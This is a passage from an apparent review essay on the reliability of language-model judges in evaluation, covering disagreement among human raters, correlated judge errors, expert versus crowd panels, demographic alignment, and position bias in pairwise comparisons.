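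Such items hurt models with a consistently cautious policy, such as refusing whenever some users would think it unsafe to comply, or asking before answering a vague request. The effect on a ranking is small but not negligible. Suppose two models are equally good on 1,000 prompts, except that one refuses on these 21 and the other complies. The cautious model wins half of the remaining 979 and none of the 21, so it gets 49% of the wins and the other gets 51%. The gap between close competitors on a leaderboard may be no larger than that, and the effect could be greater across all the prompts, since the audit covered only the most divisive twentieth.

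Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. Models would then no longer rank lower for being cautious. But this would also remove the prompts on which the models' policies differ most, so a developer who cares about refusals would still need to test for them separately.

### Why a steady verdict can still be wrong

A judge can give the same verdict consistently and still differ from the human majority. Elangovan and colleagues ran Sonnet 20 times on each MNLI item. Its alpha across its own runs fell from 0.97 on unanimous items to 0.93 on the most split ones, while its agreement with the majority fell by 28 points. On the most split items, Sonnet nearly always repeated its answer, but that answer differed from the majority's in about four cases out of ten.

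All 20 runs of a judge use the same model and prompt, so whatever leads one run to a wrong label will usually lead the others to it too. Agreement among the runs therefore does not show that the label is correct.

Other models provide a better check, but not by as much as one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 MNLI items, each labelled by 100 people. If nine judges made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would correct most of them. Kohli measured how strongly the judges' errors were correlated and used a standard formula from survey sampling to convert this into a number of independent votes:

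effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 ÷ 4.13, or 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6. Rerunning a single judge also adds little. If the errors of 20 runs had a correlation of 0.93, the runs would be worth 1.07 votes by the same formula.

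The nine judges were unanimous on 319 items. They matched the human majority on 290 of these and chose a different label on the other 29, an error rate of 9.1%. Independent judges of the same quality would have been unanimously wrong roughly 0.02% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made the problem slightly worse, raising the correlation between judges to 0.456.

Some of those 29 verdicts may be defensible, since the majority on a divided item can be wrong. But ambiguity doesn't explain the correlation, because the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. When the judges disagreed, their majority matched the human one on only 63% of items. Disagreement between models is therefore a useful sign that an item needs closer review, but unanimity doesn't show that review is unnecessary.

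### Models that answer "hard to say"

Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, found models that did become less decisive as people disagreed more. Three law-trained annotators read 220 US Supreme Court opinions and answered 14 questions about each, such as whether the author followed the text of a law or its purpose. They could choose either side or "Unknown/Hard to Say". Any two annotators gave the same answer 69% of the time. Ten models answered the same questions with the same three options.

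The researchers grouped the questions by whether the three annotators were unanimous, split two to one, or gave three different answers. All ten models chose "hard to say" least often on the unanimous questions and most often when all three annotators differed. They did this even though the prompt restricted that answer to cases where the opinion had no meaningful evidence on the question, the evidence was balanced or contradictory, or no tendency could reasonably be inferred.

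For seven of the ten models, the most common disagreement with an annotator was that the annotator picked a side and the model didn't. The other three, GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, more often picked the opposite side.

The result is encouraging, but it is partly an artifact of the voting options. Since there were only three options, three different answers always include one "hard to say". This means that for every question in the most divided group, a trained annotator found too little evidence to take a side. A model that chose "hard to say" whenever there was little evidence would produce the same trend, even if it could not predict whether people would disagree. A better test would use questions on which all the annotators took a side but not the same one.

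### Whether a tie option makes judges less decisive

The judge on MultiPref could also avoid choosing, so having that option doesn't explain why the legal models behaved differently. The MultiPref judge named no winner on 57% of the pairs that most raters called ties, but on only 26% of the diverging pairs and 24% of the strongly diverging ones. It called ties more often when the responses were close than when raters preferred opposite responses.

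A judge can reasonably take "tie" to mean that two replies are equally good. If one reply explains how to design a game about overthrowing the government and the other refuses, nobody would consider them equally good. Zhang and colleagues hold that an ideal evaluator would call such a pair a tie, but a judge that took the word literally would not. "Hard to say" describes the situation more naturally, although it could mean either that the evidence is thin or that opinion is divided.

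Other judges barely use the tie option. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* compared two ways of judging the same 7,000 pairs of responses with GPT-5. When the model scored each response separately, 59.8% of the pairs received equal scores. When it judged both responses together and could answer A, B or tie, it chose a tie for only 3.9%. The model and the responses were the same, so the difference must come from the format.

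This decisiveness was mostly useful. In 3,662 pairs, the two responses received equal scores when judged separately, but the reference labels favoured one of them. When GPT-5 compared these responses side by side, it picked a winner in 97.9% of the pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3% when the reference gap was small to 94.1% when it was large.

*Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) found a less favourable trade-off. GPT-4.1 called ties on only 4.25% of single-question comparisons from Chatbot Arena, even counting cases where both answers were poor. It agreed with the human winner 2,298 times and picked the opposite answer 1,102 times, compared with 1,862 and 817 times for a method that scores answers by the key facts they contain. GPT-4.1 therefore had 436 more matches and 285 more reversals, so about 60% of its net extra decisions matched the human choice.

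Offering a tie is therefore not enough to stop a judge from picking a winner on contested items. The wording of the option, the format and the task all differ between these studies, and the models in the legal work are about two years newer than those in the MultiPref work. To separate the effect of wording from the others, one could give the same judge a set of MultiPref pairs twice, once with "tie" and once with an option such as "readers would disagree about this".

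### Following the majority or reporting the split

The case for following the majority is strongest when splits come from mistakes. If five raters, each right 80% of the time, answer a factual question independently and split three to two, the majority is still right 80% of the time. Pooling also seems to remove noise in practice. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, taking the human coders' majority vote raised their alpha with the models by 0.08 on average, and taking the models' majority vote raised their alpha with individual coders by 0.07.

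A majority verdict also makes sense when a developer must send one answer to users it knows nothing about, because the majority's choice should please the most people. The usual tests, including the one by Calderon and colleagues, also favor majority verdicts. In the simulations in *AltRA-Test*, raters belonged to a larger or a smaller group, and each group had its own right answers. A judge that followed the larger group usually passed, and one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool.

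The argument weakens when people differ in taste or values. If 60% of users prefer short answers, the other 40% are not making a mistake, and a majority verdict goes against the same people each time. A small panel may also get the majority wrong. With this split, five randomly chosen raters will side with the minority 32% of the time.

Rankings make this worse because they add up many verdicts. Suppose a benchmark has 100 prompts, and on each, 60% of users want the model to comply and 40% want it to refuse. A judge that always follows the majority gives the complying model 100 wins and the refusing model none. The WildBench judge's 21 out of 21 is an example. If the judge reported the split instead, the score would be 60 to 40. The complying model would still rank first, but the score would no longer suggest that everyone wanted it to comply.

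Reporting the split is also risky, because it can present mistakes as opinions. In the sentence pair about the amusement park queue and the restaurant, two of five people said the second sentence followed from the first. A report that 40% of readers hold this view would be misleading, because most of them would probably change their answer if they reread the sentences.

For factual questions, following the majority is a sensible default, and contested items are best reviewed again. For refusals, style and other matters of preference, the split is more useful than the majority verdict, particularly when the verdicts are used to build a ranking. But five votes aren't enough to distinguish error from real disagreement, since two careless raters and two committed dissenters both produce a three-to-two count.

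## When two groups of raters each agree among themselves but not with each other

Sorting items by human agreement reveals only disagreements within the panel that rated them. One machine-written summary in SummEval names the wrong man as a late substitute in a football match. Three experts all gave it 1 out of 5 for factual consistency, so it counts as a consensus item. Suppose five other people all gave it a 4. It would be a consensus item within that panel too, but combining the eight ratings would make it contested, with a median of 4. A judge that gave it a 1 would match the experts exactly and differ from the second panel by three points.

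In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 trained writers and 131 lay readers to choose between passages by people and passages by AI models prompted to imitate well-known authors. The writers preferred the human passage 82.7% of the time, and the lay readers 44%. If the two groups' ratings were pooled, the resulting label would depend heavily on which group supplied more of them.

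### One judge, two panels

Elangovan and colleagues used only the expert ratings when they sorted SummEval. Five crowdworkers also rated every summary, and *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared the same judges with both groups.

The 1,600 summaries come from 16 systems that each summarised the same 100 news articles. Both panels rated coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance from 1 to 5. The judges were six Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Narayanan measured agreement with Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship. It ignores differences in strictness. These are the results for the largest judge:

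| Criterion | Judge with experts | Judge with crowd | Experts with crowd | One crowdworker with the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

A developer would find moderate agreement if they checked this judge against the experts, but almost none if they checked it against the crowd. SummEval had already reported in 2021 that the two panels' ratings were nearly uncorrelated, and it used the expert ratings from then on.

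### Noise, length and judge weakness

Careless crowdworkers would be the obvious explanation, but careless people don't predict each other's ratings at 0.62. Narayanan also estimated how well each panel's mean would correlate with the mean of a second panel of the same kind and size. For coherence, the estimates are 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowd. If both panels measured the same quality with independent errors, their means should correlate at about

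√(0.79 × 0.83) = 0.81

The actual correlation is 0.04, so correcting for rater noise would barely change it.

The disagreement doesn't seem to come from crowdworkers ignoring the four criteria and rating their overall impression each time. Their ratings do correlate more across criteria than the experts' ratings (0.54 on average, against 0.44), but their overall impression should then resemble the experts' overall rating, and the two correlate at only 0.07. The crowdworkers didn't seem to reward length either, since the correlations between their ratings and summary length range from −0.01 to 0.09.

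The judge's low correlation with the crowd isn't explained by a weak judge either, because the experts' mean rating predicts the crowd's ratings no better and larger models don't improve the prediction. From the smallest judge to the largest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55 (with a dip at 3 billion parameters), while the correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

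### What each panel's ratings distinguish

Narayanan then calculated how much of the variation in scores depends on which system wrote the summary and how much depends on which article it summarises. The first row shows the small positive shares that random scores would give.

| Scores | Share explained by system | Share explained by article |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Experts | 0.18–0.34 | 0.05–0.23 |
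| Crowd | 0.01 | 0.11–0.16 |
| Largest judge | 0.32–0.45 | 0.13–0.18 |

The experts and the judge consistently rated some systems above others. The crowd's ratings don't separate the systems at all. They vary by article instead, so the sixteen summaries of one story tend to score a little higher than the sixteen of another. The crowd's ratings are therefore useless for a benchmark meant to rank summarising systems, however well the crowdworkers agree with each other.

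It is unclear what the crowdworkers were agreeing about. Over 80% of the variation in their mean scores is repeatable, but system and article together explain less than a fifth. Most of their shared opinion must therefore be about individual summaries, yet it is almost unrelated to the experts' opinion of them. A data error that attached the crowd's ratings to the wrong summaries of the same article could produce this pattern. The crowdworkers would still agree with each other and the article effect would remain, but the system effect and the correlation with experts would disappear. Narayanan checked the data by counting rows and raters and reproducing published alphas, none of which would reveal such an error. Checking whether the crowd gave lower scores to summaries with an obvious defect, such as a repeated sentence, would help determine whether it occurred.

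The panels also followed different procedures. The experts rated everything twice and saw each other's first scores before the second round, which raised their alpha from 0.41 to 0.71. The crowdworkers rated once, without seeing anyone else's scores. Narayanan warns against concluding that crowdworkers do poor work, because these were screened native English speakers who earned about $12 an hour. The study covers only one dataset, SummEval, because it was the only one of the 13 judge-validation resources Narayanan examined that had two identifiable panels with enough separate ratings of the same items to run the full comparison.

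Narayanan tested one family of models. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, found a similar gap on the same summaries with two others, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B. On coherence, consistency and relevance, the judges' alpha with the experts was between 0.47 and 0.65, which was 0.41 to 0.97 higher than their alpha with the crowd. The gap is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of Qwen2.5, but it could still come from a problem in the data the two studies share.

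Fluency was the exception, as both judges' agreement with the experts was below zero. The experts' median score was 5 for 86% of the summaries, and Gemma gave the same score as the experts on only 13%. SummEval's summaries are entirely in lower case, and the prompt told the judges to look for capitalisation errors, so they may have penalised missing capitals that the experts overlooked. The judges still ranked the summaries in somewhat the same order as the experts.

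### Experts or lay people

When experts and lay people disagree, language-model judges don't always agree with the experts. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 choose the better of two chatbot answers to each of 25 questions on diet and 25 on mental health. Ten dietitians judged the same diet answers and ten clinical psychologists judged the same mental health answers, as did ten lay people for each subject.

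| Agreement on the better answer | Diet | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 with lay people | 80% | 80% |
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |

Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts by only four percentage points. Each field had 25 questions, so this is a difference of one question, and the whole gap between experts and lay people is four or five questions. GPT-4 is also an old model.

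The written explanations suggest that the experts noticed things the judge missed. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the user what condition they probably had from a couple of vague symptoms. In its explanations, GPT-4 tended to overlook such problems and praise detail. Agreement with lay people is a poor reason to trust a judge when experts know something that lay people don't.

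### Which demographic group a judge resembles

The most thorough recent study of demographic groups is by Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*. They compared 23 open-weight models with 971 people who had rated how offensive, polite or intimate 7,210 short texts were. Instead of using each group's majority label, they compared the model's probabilities for the five possible ratings with the spread of ratings in the group. Their similarity score is

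1 − (average number of steps the probability must move ÷ 4)

so it is 1 for identical distributions and 0 when all the ratings lie at opposite ends of the scale.

When the judges weren't told whose view to take, their ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated raters. Among models trained to follow instructions, average similarity was 0.047 higher for White raters than for Black raters. This is a modest gap, equivalent to moving about a fifth of the probability by one step on the five-point scale. The gap in similarity between men and women was less than 0.01. Some groups had fewer raters per text, which lowers their similarity to any smooth prediction. When the researchers matched the number of raters, the gaps shrank, but the order of the groups stayed the same for the instruction-trained models.

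Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group often made its ratings less similar to that group's. When the instruction-trained models were told to answer as a Black rater, their similarity to Black raters fell by 0.033 on average and by 0.074 on offensiveness. Black raters did find the comments more offensive than average, by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the instruction raised the models' ratings by 0.080, which took them further from the human ratings and apparently exaggerated a real difference. The models also rated comments as more offensive when told to answer as a woman, although women's ratings were almost exactly average.

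These results come from English texts and models of at most 70 billion parameters, but larger commercial models also agree with some groups more than others. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) found that the gap between human offensiveness ratings and those of GPT-4o and Claude grew by 0.01 points for each year of the rater's age. On the DICES-350 safety conversations, *AltRA-Test* found four models that could replace a rater drawn from the whole pool, but only Gemma 3 12B also passed within each of 13 demographic groups. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6 failed among Latinx raters, which averaging over the whole pool had hidden.

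### Judges that agree with each other

Language-model judges can also behave like a separate panel of raters. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 models graded 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam. The examiners agreed well on ten of the answers, with an alpha of 0.75. The other five answered a company-law question on which some candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the code. The official grading rules don't specify how many points to deduct for that omission. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

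On the three answers with this omission, 22 of the 26 models had an average score in or near the majority's range. Three fell in between, and only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the stricter examiner. Across all 15 answers, alpha was 0.77 among the three main judges and 0.36 among the examiners. Someone who took the judges' agreement as evidence of a clear grading standard would have missed the examiners' dispute. With only three such answers and one dissenter, the study can't show whether models follow majorities or just treat this omission as minor.

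*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) provides far more data. It uses 1,182 chatbot answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages, each rated by three people and five models, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1. Each correlation in this table is between two individual raters, so no rater has the advantage of being compared with a pooled score.

| Criterion | Judge with judge | Judge with person | Person with person | Judge–person as share of person–person |
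|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 66% |

On the last two criteria, judges agree with each other about as much as people agree with each other, but judges and people agree much less. The square-root calculation from SummEval, applied here, gives an expected correlation between a judge and a person of about 0.36 on both of those criteria and 0.50 on task quality, assuming judges and people rate the same thing with independent errors. All three actual correlations are lower, though the one for task quality is closest to its expected value.

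Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the difference to checkable requirements, which only task quality has, and call the other two criteria subjective. That label fits linguistic acceptability better than hallucinations, since whether an answer contains invented facts is a factual question. Raters may have lacked the knowledge to tell. Because only one criterion was checkable, the study can't show that checkability explains the difference. The gap between judge–judge and judge–person agreement also varied by language, from 0.227 in Bengali to almost zero in Telugu.

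### What a vote of several judges adds

Developers often average several judges or take their majority vote, hoping to approximate a human consensus. Kohli's nine judges were worth only about two independent votes, which suggests that this approach has limits.

Mukherjee and colleagues measured those limits directly by comparing averages of up to five judges with the mean of two people. They held out the third person and scored that person against the same mean. They report the results as angles, which convert to these approximate correlations:

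| Criterion | One judge | Five judges | Unlimited judges (extrapolated) | One held-out person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

On task quality, just two judges together do better than the held-out person. On the other two criteria, no number of similar judges would match that person, although on hallucinations the remaining gap is tiny and depends on the extrapolation. These comparisons use only one person, and averaging more people would raise the human score too.

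*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) compared panels of people with panels of language models on ratings of chatbot answers that contained advertising. GPT-5 matched the average opinion about as well as the mean of two randomly chosen participants. Adding more people to a panel improved the match substantially, while averaging several models helped only a little.

A unanimous vote by five model judges is therefore good evidence of what a sixth similar judge would answer. Whether it also indicates a human consensus depends on the criterion and the people concerned. A developer could reasonably use a few model judges in place of another human rater to assess task quality, but one more person would be more useful than any number of these judges for assessing linguistic acceptability.

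## Position bias when the judge has no clear favourite

When a judge compares two responses, the order in which they appear can decide which one it picks. The usual check is a swap test, in which the judge compares the same two responses in both orders. If it picks a different response the second time, its verdict has flipped. A flip means only that the pair was close for the judge, not that the item is contested.

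### When swapping the order changes the verdict

Let *d* be how much better the judge rates the first response than the second, and let *b* be a bonus for coming first. The judge picks the first response if

*d* + *b* > 0

Swapping the responses reverses the sign of *d* but leaves *b* unchanged. The judge then picks the response that is now first if

−*d* + *b* > 0

When both conditions hold, the judge has picked first place both times, so its verdict has flipped. This happens exactly when *d* lies between −*b* and *b*, meaning the gap in quality is smaller than the bonus. A judge that favours second place has a negative *b*, and its verdict flips when the gap is smaller than the size of *b*.

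The table below lists invented gaps for a judge that gives a bonus of 0.5 to whichever response comes first. The third and fourth columns show response A's lead after the bonus.

| Pair | Judge's gap (A minus B) | A first | B first | Swap test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia: people see little difference | 0.2 | 0.7, picks A | −0.3, picks B | flips |
| B has an error that people notice and the judge misses | 0.1 | 0.6, picks A | −0.4, picks B | flips |
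| Video game about overthrowing the government: people split two to two | 3.0 | 3.5, picks A | 2.5, picks A | passes |

Position bias decides the pairs that are close for the judge, and these aren't necessarily the pairs that divide human raters. A judge can change its verdict when the two answers swap places, even though people all prefer the same answer. It can also keep its verdict after the swap on a pair that polarises people.

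Even without position bias, the gap between a judge's scores for two answers to a divisive prompt can be large. WildBench's judge, which scored each answer separately, gave 8 and 3 out of 10 to two answers to the integral prompt. A position bonus would have to be worth more than five points to reverse that order. A swap test can't detect a preference for a response's length or author, because swapping the order changes neither.

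### Flips on MT-Bench and in newer tests

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested three judges on pairs of answers that were close by design. They had GPT-3.5 answer each of MT-Bench's 80 first-turn questions twice, then showed the judges each pair in both orders. GPT-4 picked the same answer in both orders in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. GPT-4 chose whichever answer came first in 30% of cases and whichever came second in only 5%.

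When the order of two answers was swapped, GPT-4 changed its verdict less often if the answers came from models of different quality. Its verdicts were consistent on 67.5% of questions when it compared GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1, 73.8% with Vicuna-13B, and 98.8% with the base model LLaMA-13B. The judge and the prompt stayed the same, so the simplest explanation is that the differences in quality grew while the advantage an answer got from its position did not.

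Those judges are now obsolete, but position bias remains. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian. They held nearly every summary to about a tenth of its article's length. Four judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders, first with the article above the summaries and then with it below, and had to pick a winner each time.

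| Judge | Flips, article above | First / second place | Flips, article below | First / second place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53% | 52% / 1% | 33% | 7% / 26% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28% | 11% / 17% | 46% | 10% / 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 27% | 15% / 12% | 49% | 8% / 40% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 25% | 19% / 6% | 24% | 11% / 12% |

(The "first / second place" columns divide the flips by which place the judge picked both times.)

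DeepSeek-V3.1 strongly favours the summary shown first when the article is above the summaries, and the one shown second when the article is below them. In seven of the eight cases, the judge favours the summary next to the article. The position bonus therefore depends on the prompt as well as the judge, and a value measured with one layout may have the wrong sign for a different layout.

Some flips come from randomness rather than position. When the researchers repeated identical prompts with the article below the summaries, GPT-OSS-120b changed its verdict about 15% of the time. A judge with that much randomness and no position bias would flip on about 15% of pairs, so randomness could account for well over half of GPT-OSS-120b's 24% flip rate. Its nearly even split between first and second place also suggests randomness. The other three judges changed their verdicts on only 2% to 13% of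 identical prompts, far below their flip rates of 33% to 49%.

Other recent tests find similar or higher rates. Lech Mazur (2026) had judges compare two lightly edited versions of the same story, and the median model flipped on 45% of pairs where it picked a winner. GPT-5.4 was the worst, at 66%. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistency rates from 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 76% for Llama 3 8B. In *mimeo* (2026), Claude Opus 5 gave the same verdict in both orders on 54% to 88% of pairs, depending on the experiment and the question. Those judges could call ties, which makes the rates hard to compare with forced-choice results.

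### What an "equal" option changes

Under the model of the judge, allowing the answer "equal" can make order disagreement more common, even though the judge no longer has to choose between responses it can't separate.

Suppose the judge now picks a winner only if its lead, including the same 0.5 bonus for first place, is more than 0.2, and otherwise answers "equal". If the gap is below 0.3, the judge picks whichever response comes first in both orders. If the gap is between 0.3 and 0.7, it picks the better response when that response comes first and answers "equal" when it comes second. It picks the same winner in both orders only when the gap is above 0.7, whereas under forced choice a gap above 0.5 was enough. Allowing "equal" therefore removes some outright flips but makes some previously consistent verdicts depend on the order.

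Zarei and colleagues found roughly this pattern. These are their results with the article above the summaries:

| Judge | Flips, forced choice | Flips, "equal" allowed | "Equal" in one order only | Total order disagreement, "equal" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.0% | 24.0% | 13.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 27.1% | 12.8% | 26.4% | 39.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 25.2% | 14.3% | 24.2% | 38.6% |
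| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53.2% | 69.8% | 0.1% | 69.8% |

Across both layouts, outright flips fell in seven of eight cases, but total order disagreement rose in six.

DeepSeek-V3.1 doesn't fit this explanation, because it answered "equal" on only one of these 1,200 pairs and its flip rate still rose by 17 percentage points. The new wording itself apparently strengthened its bias toward the answer shown first, which it chose 84.5% of the time, up from 75.6%.

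The model with a fixed bonus and a fixed threshold also can't explain GPT-5-mini's verdicts. GPT-5-mini flipped on 12.8% of pairs and answered "equal" in both orders on another 12.6%. Flips require the bonus to be larger than the threshold, while ties in both orders require it to be no larger. The bonus or the threshold must therefore vary between pairs, or some of the verdicts must be due to randomness.

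Adding a reflection step worked better. Judges first assessed each summary separately, then compared the two on four criteria and could answer "equal". Total disagreement between the two presentation orders was 44% to 65% lower than when judges used the same criteria without reflection or an "equal" option. However, the judges that used reflection picked the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and answered "equal" both times in 51% to 67%. There were no human ratings, so it is unclear whether people would also have found those summaries equally good.

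### How consistency changes with the quality gap

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, collected over 150,000 judgements from 15 judges to study position bias. On MT-Bench, the judges compared answers from about 30 models with answers from Vicuna-13B. Consistency ranged from 57% for Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro to 82% for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Judges were generally more consistent when the quality gap between the two models was larger, as the simple model predicts.

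But Shi and colleagues calculated the gap from the judges' own verdicts. They gave a model one point for each consistent win and half a point for each tie or flip, then measured how far its win rate was from 50%. This definition creates part of the relationship, because it makes a large gap impossible when consistency is low. If a judge flips on 60% of the comparisons, a model can win at most the other 40% outright and get another 30% from the flips, so its win rate can't exceed 70% and the gap can't exceed 20 points.

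The low consistency between evenly matched models is more informative, because it doesn't follow from the formula. A judge could have consistently preferred one model on half the questions and the other on the rest. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), which sorts pairs by their distance in a ranking, also finds that close pairs account for most inconsistency, and points out that a well-calibrated judge will often be inconsistent on them.

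A consistent judge can still be wrong. On MT-Bench's maths questions, judges gave the same verdict in both orders 86% of the time, compared with 36% on humanities questions. But in a separate test on ten maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. Showing GPT-4 three example judgements raised its consistency on the paired GPT-3.5 answers from 65% to 77.5%, but its agreement with people on MT-Bench stayed about the same.

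### Whether judges flip where people split

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to test, item by item, whether judges change their verdict more often when the answer order is swapped on pairs that split human raters. Existing studies sort pairs by model quality or rank, which can't distinguish a close pair from a polarised one.

The nearest result comes from *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a statistical method that combines human votes with a judge's verdicts on each pair in both orders. On 1,000 pairs of SummEval summaries, the method's uncertainty about the winner had a rank correlation of 0.40 with disagreement among the eight human raters. Because the method also uses human votes, the correlation doesn't show that verdict flips between orders would predict human disagreement on their own. Some of that disagreement is also between SummEval's experts and its crowdworkers.

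Jha ran three judges in both orders on 2,500 MultiPref pairs and so has most of the data for a direct test. One could use the human ratings to sort the pairs into consensus, close and polarised, then count how often the verdicts flip in each group. I expect many flips on close pairs and few on polarised ones, which would fit the earlier finding that a judge called fewer ties on polarised MultiPref pairs than on close ones.

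### What the usual remedies do to contested items

Researchers commonly deal with flips by counting them as ties, showing each pair only once in a random order, or dropping the flipped pairs. The effect of each method depends on whether and why the judge flipped.

| Pair | Flips counted as ties | Random order | Flips dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close for both people and the judge | a suitable tie | an arbitrary winner | pair left out |
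| Close for the judge, clear to people | a wrong tie | wrong half the time | judge's failure left out |
| Polarised for people, clear to the judge | same winner | same winner | same winner |

None of the remedies helps with the polarised pair, because they affect only verdicts that position could change, and the judge's verdict on this pair is the same in either order.

The choice of remedy can still change the agreement figure a lot. Suppose a person picks a winner in each of 1,000 pairs. The judge changes its pick on 300 of them when the order is swapped, and matches the person on 560 of the other 700. If those 300 count as ties, agreement is 56%. If the judge instead sees each pair once, in random order, it matches the person on about half of the 300 by chance, and agreement is about 71%. If the researchers drop the 300 pairs, agreement is 80%.

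Zheng and colleagues counted a pair as a tie if the judge's verdict changed when the answers swapped places, and this rule is still common. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), for example, has GPT-5.1 judge each pair in both orders and counts inconsistent verdicts as ties. A tie may be reasonable for a close pair, but the number of ties also depends on the size of the bonus the judge gives to its favoured position. For pairs with quality gaps of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, a judge with a bonus of 0.2 produces one tie and a judge with a bonus of 0.8 produces three. The second judge's extra ties come from its stronger position bias, although they can look like caution.

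The summaries of the Guardian articles also suggest that a flip differs from a considered tie. When judges called two summaries equal in both orders, the summaries were noticeably more similar to each other (0.893 on average) than when judges picked a winner (0.865). The summaries in flipped pairs were hardly more similar than those in consistent pairs (0.876 against 0.868). These figures measure similarity in content and wording, not in quality, so they are only indirect evidence.

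In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) studied a different bias, a preference for answers that display citations, and distinguished three kinds of tie. A tie is correct when the two answers have the same content, and reasonable when people also find the pair too close to call. But when people see a real difference, a tie loses information the judge was supposed to provide.

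The test of the last case used 100 pairs of answers that reached the same correct conclusion. In each pair, one answer gave its full reasoning, while the other left out a step but displayed citations. Both human annotators preferred the fuller answer in 91 pairs. Stricter instructions to ignore citations stopped judges from choosing the worse, cited answer, but also turned some correct verdicts into ties. Judges still chose correctly at least 93% of the time when one answer was plainly wrong, so a check using only obvious errors would not have shown that correct verdicts were becoming ties.

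Counting flips as ties carries the same risk, since it treats the two answers about Canberra the same way as the answer with the missed error. Polarised pairs don't fit any of the three kinds of tie. Zhao and colleagues represent uncertainty with close pairs, on which their two annotators gave the same label 96% of the time.

Randomising the order of the two answers has almost the same effect on a ranking as counting flips as ties, because each model wins about half of the pairs that would have flipped. It also takes half as many calls to the judge as testing both orders. If 300 pairs out of 1,000 would have flipped, chance would typically move a model's win rate by less than one percentage point. But anyone who uses the individual verdicts, for example as training data, gets an arbitrary label on each of those pairs and can't tell which labels are arbitrary.

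**Dropping flips.** This removes pairs that are close for the judge, just as leaving out ties did for the 85% figure on MT-Bench. Jha reports agreement only on the pairs where each judge was consistent:

| Judge | Flips | Pairs left, of 2,500 | Agreement with crowd majority | Agreement with expert majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 44.6% | 1,383 | 53.8% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24.5% | 1,884 | 47.9% | 42.7% |
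| Gemma 4 26B | 23.7% | 1,904 | 46.9% | 43.2% |

The judge that flips most often has the highest agreement with both panels. It may be better at judging the pairs it has left, but it has also lost almost half of the sample, probably including many of the hardest pairs. A fair comparison would score all three judges on the same pairs. Jha's main estimate includes every pair, but it compares agreement with the two panels rather than ranking the judges.

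### Correcting for the bonus

A more ambitious approach is to estimate the position bonus and subtract it. *BayesJudge* models the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that the judge picks A over B as the sum of the judge's preference and its position bonus. Reversing the order changes the sign of the bonus but not of the preference, so averaging the log-odds from the two orders gives the preference alone.

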